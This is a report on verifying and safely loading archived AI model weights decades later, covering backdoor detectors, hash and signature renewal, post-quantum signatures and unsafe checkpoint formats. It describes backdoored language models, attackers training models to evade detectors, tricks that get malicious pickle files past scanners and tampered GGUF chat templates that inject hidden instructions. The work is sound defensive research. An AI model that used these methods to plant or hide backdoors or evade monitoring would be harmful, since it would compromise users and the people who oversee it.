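| *Lazare, veni foras*, automatic detector | Model files | Edited versions of models with 8 to 31 billion weights | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

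These rates apply only to the kinds of backdoor tested. Bulut's method found 40 of 47 backdoors that redirected web requests to another address, but none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address and none of the 48 in adapters. Running the model on six example tasks found 46 of the 47 redirecting backdoors. False alarm rates also vary greatly between tools. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), a forensic tool flagged all five backdoored models as suspicious, but also all 17 clean ones.

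Few studies test a detector against an attacker who knows how it works, which is a much harder test. Bulut did not, but Khilar did and found that such an attacker could train a model to evade the measurement without weakening the backdoor. The method failed on all eight models trained this way. Traces of the trigger remained in individual layers, so a modified detector might find them, but the attacker could adapt again.

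When tampering is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector's false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one archived model in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and a detector has Bulut's rates of 85% detection and 2.2% false alarms. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 85 of the 100 with backdoors and about 2,200 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 27 would be real. A model that passed would still have roughly a 1 in 6,500 chance of containing a backdoor. A failed hash check, by contrast, means the bytes have changed, unless the checking machine or the recorded hash is wrong.

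Some detectors could instead protect users while a model restored from storage is running. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a method for detecting inputs that activate a backdoor. The method caught them even in a model built to evade detectors that read internal activity, but this monitoring can't establish whether the stored file is the original.

### If the reference hash is lost

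A custodian who has lost the reference hash should first look for another record of it in old fixity logs, a signed manifest or a storage provider's records. Even a simple checksum in an old backup can help rule out decay, though not tampering.

The next step is to compare all surviving copies. Say the company has two copies of the 2 TB model on disk and one on an offline tape. Staff hash all 400 shards of each copy and find that 399 match across all three, but shard 217 on the tape differs from both disk copies. They then compare that shard tensor by tensor to find which weights differ and by how much.

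The pattern of differences often suggests their cause. A single flipped bit or one damaged block points to a storage fault. Tiny differences in nearly every weight suggest that someone converted the file or trained the model further. A change to only one or two tensors that leaves their values looking ordinary is more suspicious, because targeted edits can look like this. The pattern isn't proof, because an attacker can spread a change widely.

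Tampering is much easier to detect by comparing two copies of a model than by examining one. In an earlier experiment, Bulut gave a language model 17 pairs, each with one clean and one backdoored model, and it picked the backdoored one every time. When it judged models singly, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. The paired test was easier partly because one model in each pair was always backdoored. Two archived copies may differ for innocent reasons. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) similarly found that leading AI models reading only the weights could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what it had been altered to do.

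Staff still have to decide which version of shard 217 is the original. The two matching disk copies are only weak evidence against the tape if one administrator could write to both disks, or if a repair program copied one disk onto the other. If the tape dates from 2026 and the logs show that nobody has mounted it since, it is better evidence of the original. Staff could also run the model with each version and compare its answers with those saved when it was in service. If the evidence remains unclear, the custodian should keep both versions and record the uncertainty.

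For the same reason, a match between the developer's copy and one held by a cloud company that once served the model is more convincing than a match among five copies under one administrator. Once staff have chosen a version, they should record its hash outside the company, along with the reasons for their choice.

### Changes made before the hash

Later hash checks won't detect a backdoor planted before the first hash, whether during or after training. If the model had the backdoor while it was in service, it should pass, because a faithful copy has to include the backdoor. But if someone added it after the model left service, the archive has preserved a model that nobody used.

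Hashing a model's weights soon after training leaves less time for changes that the hash can't reveal. If a model finishes training in January 2026 and the company first hashes it when it retires in January 2028, insiders have two years to alter the file without causing a hash mismatch. Hashing it on the day training ends reduces this to hours.

Changes during training are harder to rule out. Doing so would require a record of how the model was made, which should include hashes of the training data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. If two checkpoints are a week apart and only the later one has a backdoor, investigators know which week to examine. Keeping the data itself would let them search it for a trigger discovered years later.

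The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows why the record must also cover the random numbers used in training. In their second result, a dishonest trainer uses the right data and algorithm, so a record of those alone would not reveal the tampering. They suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. The trainer would then have to prove that it had used them, which takes considerably more work than the training.

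An accurate hash also lets a researcher in 2056 confirm that they are running better detectors on exactly the file that the developer stored in 2026. If they find a backdoor, they should keep the original as evidence and try to repair a copy, because Reese and colleagues found that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

### What would settle the question

Inspection cannot prove that a file is bit-identical to the original, because a weight with a different last bit is just as plausible as the right one. It is an open question whether inspection could replace a hash for the more modest purpose of showing that nobody has made a harmful change.

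A convincing test would use models as large as those in real archives. Attackers who knew exactly how the detector worked would alter some of them, and the detector would examine each model without a trusted copy. The test would also report how often the detector raised false alarms on clean models with ordinary histories of fine-tuning and conversion. It would need many altered models, because a detector that finds 14 out of 14 backdoors could still have a miss rate of up to 19%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 would require it to find about 3,000 out of 3,000.

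If someone extended the second result of Goldwasser and colleagues to ordinary language models, with a practical method that also worked on finished weights, no computationally feasible inspection could replace a trusted hash.

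## Can a signature made today still be checked in fifty years?

Since inspection can't replace a trusted hash, a custodian has to be able to prove, decades later, who recorded the hash and when. Signatures and timestamps provide that proof, but the certificates behind them expire and the mathematics can fail. Suppose a developer signs the manifest of the 2 TB model in December 2026 and a researcher checks the signature in 2076. The researcher needs:

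- a signature algorithm that nobody has broken, or proof that the signature is older than the first practical attack
- the developer's public key
- proof that the key belonged to the developer in 2026
- software that can do the check, or a description exact enough to write it from

The last item is the easiest to secure, because published standards define the common algorithms in full. The first and third depend on dates.

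### Expired certificates

A certificate authority vouches for a key only for a limited period. If the developer's certificate runs from January 2026 to January 2028, the researcher in 2076 can't rule out that someone obtained the key in 2040, signed an altered manifest and wrote "2026" on it. A trusted timestamp from December 2026 shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid, so the later expiry doesn't matter. The developer should also save the authority's list of revoked certificates from that month, to show that this one was not on it.

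The same reasoning applies if the signature algorithm is broken. If someone learns to forge these signatures in 2045, a signature that provably existed in 2026 is still good evidence.

The signing date has to come from someone other than the signer. Minisign, a small tool for signing files, can attach a signed comment such as a date or version number. Denis (2026) explains in *Minisign 2 is here* that he designed these comments to stop people passing off an old version as the current one. They can't show that a key was stolen, because the thief can sign any date.

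A timestamp is also a signature, and its certificate typically lasts about ten years. A fifty-year archive therefore needs a series of timestamps, each covering the one before.

### If Sigstore closes

Sigstore's certificates expire after ten minutes, so a verifier needs the public log or a timestamping service to show that the signature was made in that time. A researcher in 2076 would also need the public keys that Sigstore's certificate authority and log used in 2026. Sigstore distributes these keys in a small file, which nobody will be publishing if the service ends. Five people hold the root keys that protect this file, and three of them must sign any change.

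The developer should therefore save the following offline, in several places:

- the signature bundle, including the proof of the log entry
- the file of trusted keys from the time of signing
- the log's root from that time, with any signatures from outside witnesses
- the identity that signed, with evidence that it belonged to the developer
- the source code of the checking program, with one model that should pass and one that should fail

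All of this except the test models takes up a few megabytes, and the test models can be tiny. An attacker might replace the saved key file, so the developer should also record its hash outside the company.

Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen login only if the software is sound. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let anyone with a single stolen login token gain permanent signing access.

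### Evidence Records, step by step

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, also known as RFC 4998, defined a standard way to keep a series of timestamps. Suppose the 2 TB model has 400 shards and four supporting files. An Evidence Record for it would work as follows:

1. **Hash the files.** Staff compute the SHA-256 hash of each of the 404 files.
2. **Build a tree.** The software combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that one root covers all the files.
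3. **Get a timestamp.** An outside service signs the root with the date and time. One timestamp is enough for any number of files.
4. **Keep the path for each file.** To connect one file to the root, the record needs at most nine other hashes, or 288 bytes. Staff can later delete one file without spoiling the proof for the others.
5. **Renew the timestamp.** Before its certificate expires or its signature algorithm weakens, staff hash the old timestamp and have a service sign that hash with a new date. The new timestamp joins the old one in a chain.
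6. **Renew the hash.** Before SHA-256 itself weakens, staff read every file again and hash it with a new function. They also hash all the earlier timestamps with the new function, join that value to each file's new hash, and hash each pair. These results form a new tree, whose root gets a new timestamp. This starts a second chain.
7. **Verify.** The researcher checks the files against the first tree and the second. Each timestamp must have been valid when the next one covered it, and SHA-256 must have been secure when the second chain began. Only the latest timestamp has to be valid in 2076.

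*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Brandner and Hunter, 2004), an early draft of the standard, calls step 5 "simple" renewal and step 6 "complex". Renewing a timestamp means hashing a few kilobytes, which takes seconds, and the model can stay in storage. Renewing the hash means reading all 2 TB, which takes over two hours on one hard drive. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, has the same split. According to its documentation, *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, the function for renewing a hash takes the original data as an input, whereas timestamp renewal works on the existing timestamps.

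A developer could easily get step 6 wrong by making an Evidence Record for the manifest alone. Rehashing the manifest with a new function is quick, and the software will report success, but the manifest still lists SHA-256 hashes of the shards. Once SHA-256 fails, an attacker could swap a shard without changing the manifest. To prevent this, staff have to rehash the shards with the new function and list the new hashes.

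They should also check every file against its old hash during the same reading. Otherwise, if shard 217 has decayed, the new tree will cover the damaged version, and nobody may notice until 2076.

*Extensible Markup Language Evidence Record Syntax (XMLERS)* (Jerman Blazic, Saljic and Gondrom, 2011) defines an XML version of the format. This version is bulkier than the original, but people can read much of it in a text editor, which would help a programmer who had to write new checking software.

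### Fifty years of the 2 TB example

The following timeline assumes that timestamp certificates last ten years and that SHA-256 starts to look weak in the late 2040s, which is a guess.

| Year | Reason | Action | Data to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | The developer archives the model | Hash all files, sign the manifest, get the first timestamp | 2 TB |
| 2030 | RSA signatures are about to lose official support | Renew the timestamp with a post-quantum signature | Kilobytes |
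| 2039 | The 2030 certificate expires next year | Renew the timestamp | Kilobytes |
| 2048 | Cryptographers expect collisions in SHA-256 | Renew the hash | 2 TB |
| 2057 | The 2048 certificate expires next year | Renew the timestamp | Kilobytes |
| 2066 | The 2057 certificate expires next year | Renew the timestamp | Kilobytes |
| 2075 | The 2066 certificate expires next year | Renew the timestamp | Kilobytes |
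| 2076 | The researcher checks the model | Compute both hashes of every file in one reading | 2 TB |

The 2030 date comes from NIST, the American standards agency. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plans for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common basis for signatures. NIST will deprecate both at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). The final cut-off is 2035, with a federal milestone of 2031 for new signatures, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

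The work in this timeline is trivial for a custodian who already reads the model once a year, because staff can compute a new hash during that check, but remembering to do it is difficult. If everyone forgot the 2039 renewal, a strict checking program would reject the record from 2040 on. A researcher might still accept the record if nobody had broken the algorithm or stolen the service's key by the time of the next renewal, but would have to justify accepting it with other evidence.

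### How SHA-1 aged

The history of SHA-1, the predecessor of SHA-256's family, suggests how much warning a custodian might get before a hash function becomes unsafe. NIST published SHA-1 in 1995. Its output is 160 bits, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. NIST stopped allowing SHA-1 for most new signatures after 2013. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. By 2020 an attack that lets the attacker choose a different beginning for each file cost tens of thousands of dollars.

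Custodians had twelve years between the first serious warning about SHA-1 and the first actual collision. As with MD5, the attacks did not provide a practical way to find a second preimage, so an honestly archived file with a securely recorded SHA-1 hash from 2000 was still safe from substitution after 2017.

A dishonest archiver needs only a collision, but has to find it before recording the hash. A model hashed with SHA-1 in 2000 is therefore probably trustworthy even if the archiver was dishonest, because no collision attack was known then. A SHA-1 hash recorded in 2020 would be little evidence of this. Likewise, if someone learns to make SHA-256 collisions in 2050, a dishonest developer can't use them to replace a model hashed in 2026, because that would take a second preimage.

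Collisions are still a good reason to renew. They are usually an early sign that a hash function is failing, and they can undermine the timestamps sooner than the files. In 2008 researchers used MD5 collisions to trick a certificate authority into signing a harmless certificate whose signature was also valid for a false one, which let them issue certificates for any website. A timestamping service that kept using a weak hash function could be tricked in a similar way.

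A custodian can guard against the sudden failure of a hash function by listing two hashes for each file from the start, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256, which have quite different designs. Both can be computed in one read of the model. If SHA-256 failed without warning, the SHA3-256 hashes would still identify the original.

### Signatures based on lattices and on hashes

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. NIST standardized two main replacements in 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which rest on different mathematics.

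ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is solving equations that contain small unknown errors. In a small example, s is a secret whole number and each result is the remainder after division by 17. If 5s plus an error of −1, 0 or 1 leaves 16, then s could be 0, 3 or 10. If 7s plus another such error leaves 4, only 3 fits both equations. Trying every value works for one unknown, but nobody knows a practical method for the many hundreds of unknowns in ML-DSA.

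SLH-DSA relies only on a hash function. To sign a single yes-or-no answer, the signer picks two secret random numbers, one for each answer, and publishes their hashes. To sign "yes", they reveal the first number, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. Forging a "no" would require reversing the hash of the second number. Each pair works only once, so SLH-DSA refines this idea and uses layers of Merkle trees to join a vast number of one-time keys under a single short public key.

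| | ML-DSA | SLH-DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Security rests on | Lattice problems with extra algebraic structure | A hash function |
| Smallest standard signature | 2,420 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| Public key at that level | 1,312 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Signing speed | Fast | Much slower |

*Cloudflare Adds Post-Quantum DNSSEC to 1.1.1.1 Resolver* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how even 2,420-byte signatures strain the internet's address system. Denis complains that most post-quantum signature schemes are slow or have large keys or signatures, and that some turned out to be insecure against ordinary computers. An archive signs each model only a few times in fifty years, so it can tolerate SLH-DSA's larger size and slower speed. SLH-DSA also adds almost no new risk, because the archive already depends on a hash function, while ML-DSA would make it depend on lattices too.

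### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, for some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. The algorithm is quasi-polynomial, which means that the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. For example, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises an exponential count of 2^n steps from 2^256 to 2^512, but raises a quasi-polynomial count of n^(log₂ n) steps only from 2^64 to 2^81. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that these problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he noted that the algorithm was apparently impractical even for someone with a large quantum computer.

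The real attack takes far more operations than in this example. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the rank k is the number of components. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by raising k, the change against which the new method gains least. The panel estimated that even for the smallest version of ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks that are already infeasible.

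The panel expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It advises organizations to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and make each scheme easy to replace. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, tells current users of ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a hasty change could introduce mistakes. On December 3 NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections given what AI can now do.

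Ryan's advice suits a web service, which can switch algorithms later. An archive can also switch if it renews its timestamps, but a developer that wants one signature to last fifty years without maintenance has a stronger reason to prefer SLH-DSA. Anthropic's results do not affect SLH-DSA, and a theoretical attack may become practical in less than the twelve years it took for SHA-1.

An archive could also use two signatures. *Two Signatures, One Certificate* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a new standard that combines ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme, so that a forger has to break both. The RSA or elliptic-curve signature would add no protection against a large quantum computer, so an archive would do better with separate ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures on the same manifest. Software that supports these signatures may be harder to find. According to *MITRE PQC Capability Development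 Report* (Ivezic, 2026), MITRE, an American research organization, found that products support post-quantum signatures less often than post-quantum key exchange.

### The warning about cryptography now in use

Other discoveries may matter more for existing signatures. On December 2 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that they did not name the algorithms. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

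Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's accompanying guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In it, the agency tells operators to look for such curves, including P-256 and the one behind Ed25519 signatures, but accepts RSA and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the announcements mention no advance in quantum hardware.

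Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more cautious. NIST rates P-256 as about equal to RSA with 3,072-bit keys, yet the NSA tolerates weaker 2,048-bit RSA in old systems and does not mention P-256. This may be because the agency knows of no old system that needs P-256. But Chrome is also about to stop trusting P-256 in the certificates that authorities use to issue other certificates, while still accepting 2,048-bit RSA in them, which supports Valsorda's reading. Garrett stresses that it is not publicly known how weak P-256 might be. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, and Denis knew of no practical attack on Ed25519.

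If Valsorda is right, many model signatures are at risk. Sigstore's usual tools sign with P-256, and its logs have used both P-256 and Ed25519. A forger could work out the secret key from the public certificate and sign an altered manifest, but would also need a log entry from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. They could fake that entry by forging the log's signature on a false root. They could not insert it into the real log, because the log's Merkle tree depends on SHA-256, not a key. A root saved in 2026 by libraries or other outsiders would expose the forgery. The NSA's list covers only key exchange, signatures and certificates, so it is not evidence for or against the security of SHA-256.

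A timestamp can preserve trust in a signature only if the timestamp is older than the attack, and the public does not know when this secret attack became possible. A researcher in 2076 might reasonably accept a P-256 signature with a secure timestamp from 2025 but hesitate over one from December 2026. Developers that have signed models with 256-bit curves should get new timestamps that use RSA or a post-quantum signature now, without waiting for details of the attack.

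### Renewable signatures or published hashes?

Supporters of Evidence Records want machine-checkable proof with an exact date and a named signer. Keyfactor, a security company that works on Bouncy Castle, says the format can keep a timestamp meaningful long after its original expiry. A company can keep all the records private until it needs them, and the same routine works for one file or a million.

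The alternative is to publish the manifest's hash so widely, for instance in newspapers and libraries, that nobody could change every copy. There is no secret key to steal or certificate to expire, and even a complete break of RSA, elliptic curves and lattices would leave the record intact. The main weakness of renewal is that someone has to remember to do it, whereas a newspaper on microfilm can survive neglect.

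A bare hash does not identify its author, though. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted the hash of the main paper's title to prove later that he had known it. Readers knew the claim was his only because it came from his account. Aaronson recounts that someone used AI models to guess the title and matched it to the hash before Hoskinson revealed it. Nobody could guess a model's manifest this way, but a developer would have to publish its own name and the model's name beside the hash.

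A published hash also has to be renewed. If SHA-256 lost its resistance to second preimages, an attacker could make a different file that matched the hash held in every library. The developer would have to read the model again and publish a new hash before that happened. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed both printing hashes in newspapers and renewing timestamps in their 1992 paper.

The choice depends on whether one trusts an organization to keep up a small task for fifty years or libraries to keep a few lines of text for that long, and libraries have the better record. A developer with a few dozen models also has so few hashes that publishing them costs little, so if it does only one thing, it should publish them. Signing the manifest as well shows who vouched for the model, and an Evidence Record adds an exact date and a quick automatic check.

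### When to renew

A custodian should name someone to review the evidence every year, since an attack that its discoverers keep secret produces no event to react to. Some events call for action before the next review:

- **A timestamp's certificate has less than two years left, or the service announces that it will close.** Renew the timestamp with another service.
- **A standards body sets an end date for a signature algorithm, or a government warns about one.** Renew the timestamp with a different kind of signature, without waiting for the deadline.
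- **Someone steals a key from a timestamping service, certificate authority or log, or may have done so.** Get a new timestamp elsewhere, and save any independent evidence of the old one's date.
- **Sigstore changes its keys or its log.** Save the new file of trusted keys beside the old one.
- **Researchers publish a collision in the hash function, or an attack that makes one much cheaper.** Renew the hash at the next full reading, and within a year at most.
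- **Researchers make progress on second preimages.** Read the whole model and renew the hash at once.

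## Is it safe to open an old checkpoint?

Loading a checkpoint in 2076 may be dangerous even if the hash matches and the signature is still good. The danger depends on the serialization format, which is the set of rules software uses to write weights to a file and read them back. Some formats hold only numbers and labels, but others hold instructions that the loader carries out, so whoever wrote the file can run code on the machine that opens it.

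### A pickle file is a small program

Python, the language most AI researchers use, has a built-in format for saving almost any object, known as pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. The loader follows them from first to last and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, where each instruction adds values to the top or takes them off. A pickle that rebuilds the fraction 3/4 could work like this:

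| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Finds "Fraction" in Python's module for fractions | Fraction |
| Push | Adds the pair (3, 4) | Fraction, (3, 4) |
| Call | Takes both off and calls Fraction with 3 and 4 | 3/4 |
| Stop | Returns the top value | Empty |

The instructions in a checkpoint call functions that rebuild tensors. But whoever writes the file can name nearly any function on the machine in the import step, including one that passes commands to the operating system. The loader calls that function before the user sees any result. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The *pickle* page of the Python documentation warns users to "only unpickle data you trust" and never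 to load a file that someone could have tampered with.

### How many models still use pickle

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Because the second study covers only new repositories, the two figures don't measure the change in overall pickle use. Most new models probably use safer formats while the old files stay where they are. An archive of retired models is more like the March 2025 sample.

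### Scanners and their blind spots

A scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them and looks for suspicious function names. Some scanners use a list of dangerous functions, so they miss any that aren't on it. Others flag everything outside a list of harmless functions, which causes many false alarms. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on about 700 harmless models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 25% of those it could read, and the strictest scanner, Fickling, flagged over 99%. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in popular new repositories "unsafe", and the researchers found nothing malicious in them.

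Scanners also miss attacks because a scanner and a loader can interpret the same file differently. Pickle has no official specification. Python comes with two programs that load pickles and a third, used by many scanners, that lists their instructions. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) generated random pickles, ran them through all three programs and found 14 kinds of disagreement. Four of these could get a malicious file past scanners such as those on Hugging Face. Attackers had already uploaded models there that loaded normally but made the scanner stop with an error.

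Qin and colleagues also found that none of the three scanners could read seven test files with unusual packaging, although the normal loading software could. In another attack, early instructions in the file change a table of abbreviations that Python keeps, so a later instruction can import a dangerous function without naming it. One scanner, ModelScan, read files using this attack and reported nothing wrong.

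The DITTO scanner uses the normal loading software to find the pickle, records what its instructions would do, and uses a language model to check whether those actions make sense for rebuilding a model. In its developers' test, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. A scanner that misses about 3% of similar attacks could still catch all 92, and future attackers will try different attacks.

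### PyTorch's restricted mode

PyTorch, the library most researchers use to build models, added a safer way to load pickles in 2022. Its "weights-only" mode refuses to import anything outside a short list of functions needed to rebuild tensors. At first, users had to turn it on. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's forum, announced that the mode would become the default in version 2.6, which came out in January 2025. PyTorch described the change as an important security improvement, although it would stop some existing programs from working.

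The mode also blocks many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that the mode would block. Some libraries turn the mode off so users can load such models. The researchers' alternative, PickleBall, analyses each library's source code to work out which functions its models need. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

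Restricted mode was also less secure than users had been told. In April 2025, a security researcher disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run commands even with the mode on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, so people who had turned the mode on had been exposed for more than two years. PyTorch's documentation had treated the mode as safe, according to the disclosure reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*.

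Version 2.6 fixed that flaw but contained another. *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory, and possibly run code, in any version before 2.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two releases of the Debian operating system, as vulnerable. A custodian who saved version 2.6.0 beside a model in 2025 because it fixed the earlier flaw would therefore have archived a loader with a vulnerability that nobody had yet disclosed.

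### Safetensors byte by byte

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to avoid the problem. According to docs.rs' *Safetensors*, a safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numerical values.

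For example, a file with one tensor, "w", that holds the two bfloat16 weights 0.5 and 1.0 could be 68 bytes long. Its header would be:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,4]}}
```

This is 55 characters, and a space at the end makes it 56. In hexadecimal, the whole file is:

| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | The header is 56 bytes long (38 in hexadecimal) |
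| 9–64 | The text above and one space | Tensor "w" occupies the first four bytes of the data |
| 65–68 | 00 3F 80 3F | 0.5 and 1.0, each with its lower byte first |

The loader can check all of this by arithmetic. Two weights at two bytes each need four bytes, which matches the positions 0 to 4, and 8 + 56 + 4 equals the file size. In the 2 TB example, each 5-gigabyte shard would have its own header, typically a few kilobytes long.

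The safetensors format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a correctly written loader doesn't run any code from the file. This restriction also means the file can't describe the model's architecture, as *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) points out. The custodian therefore has to keep the configuration and inference code separately.

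Hugging Face and two other AI organisations, EleutherAI and Stability AI, commissioned an audit of the safetensors library from the security company Trail of Bits. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings, none of high severity, and Hugging Face resolved nine. The exception was that the format allows empty tensors, which PyTorch sometimes produces. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* gives the sponsors' conclusion in its title. The audit itself took two people one week, and three of its findings matter for archives:

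- **Extra data.** The loader accepted files with anything added after the last tensor. The auditors used this to make files that were valid in two formats at once, so that one program could load a safetensors model and another a completely different Keras model. The loader now rejects such files.
- **Repeated names.** If a header lists "w" twice with different positions, Python's standard JSON reader uses the last entry and a popular reader for the Go language uses the first. The two programs would load different weights from the same file, with the same hash. The official library rejects repeated names, but some independent ones did not.
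- **The converter.** The script that turned pickle files into safetensors loaded the pickle without restrictions, so a malicious file could attack anyone who tried to make it safe. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation.

Safetensors was the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face by April 2026, when the company handed the project to the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) mentions plans to use the format inside PyTorch. But a safe format for the weights doesn't protect against flaws in the software that loads them. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image-generating models that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this.

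### GGUF and Keras

GGUF is a common format for running language models on personal computers. It stores the settings, tokenizer, chat template and weights in one file, which helps an archive keep the tokenizer with the weights. The usual GGUF software runs the template in a restricted environment where it can only arrange text, but a tampered template can still add hidden instructions to the model's prompt.

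*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a Windows program after the last tensor, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders do not read. Days later, the attacker changed the chat templates so that the models' output prompted users to run a command that would start the hidden program. A hash recorded on the day of upload would have exposed the template change but not the hidden program, which was in the file from the start.

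Keras, another library for building models, saves the architecture along with the weights. Kellas and colleagues list its older file format, H5, among those that can run code during loading. The code can be in a Lambda layer, for example, which lets the model's author include any Python function as a step in the model. Keras stores the function in Python's internal "marshal" format, and the Python documentation does not guarantee that other versions of Python can read it. An old Keras file with such a layer could therefore be unsafe to load, and also unreadable in a newer version of Python.

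### A matching hash on a harmful file

These warnings also apply to a company's own models, because an insider can tamper with them. The ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's models did so partly by putting malicious code into checkpoints, according to mikaylagawarecki. If an insider does this before archiving, later hash checks will pass, and the code will run with the access of whoever loads the file. If that person can write to the archive, the code could alter other retired models and the hashes stored beside them.

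The hash of a pickle file also doesn't cover the functions the file calls, because the file contains only their names. In the fraction example, someone could replace the function named "Fraction", and the unchanged file would then produce a different result. The same applies to a checkpoint that uses functions from a developer's own software.

More often, the function will be missing. If a checkpoint refers to a module that the developer renamed in 2031, loading it in 2056 will fail until someone finds the old module. Python's developers promise that new versions will read old pickles, with some extra work for files from before Python 3. That promise covers the pickle format, but not PyTorch or a company's internal code. The only way to load the file may therefore be to run old software, whose security holes will be public by then.

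### Convert now, or keep the original and isolate it?

One policy is to leave the checkpoint in its original format and open it only on an isolated machine. The file stays bit-identical, so the original hashes, signatures and timestamps still apply. No converter can damage it, and the developer does no extra work for models that nobody revives. But the staff of 2056 would need a working copy of the old software and would have to remember that the file is dangerous. They may also have nobody to ask if a function is missing.

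The other policy is to convert the weights to a format such as safetensors when the model goes into the archive. At that point the loading software still works, and the engineers who built the model are still there to compare the converted version with the one in service. Conversion can lose information, though. For example, some models use the same tensor under two names, and a converter may keep only one name. Conversion also produces a file with a new hash, and whether that file still counts as the same model is a separate question.

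It is better to convert the checkpoint when archiving it, while people still know how to do this risky and difficult work. The developer should also keep the original as evidence in case anyone doubts the conversion. For the 2 TB example, this means storing 4 TB, which is cheap. A developer that already saves its weights in safetensors can skip the conversion.

### The safe order of steps

The same procedure works at archiving or decades later:

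1. **Verify.** Staff hash the original files and check the manifest's signature before any other program opens them. Hashing is safe because it treats a file as plain bytes and carries out no instructions.
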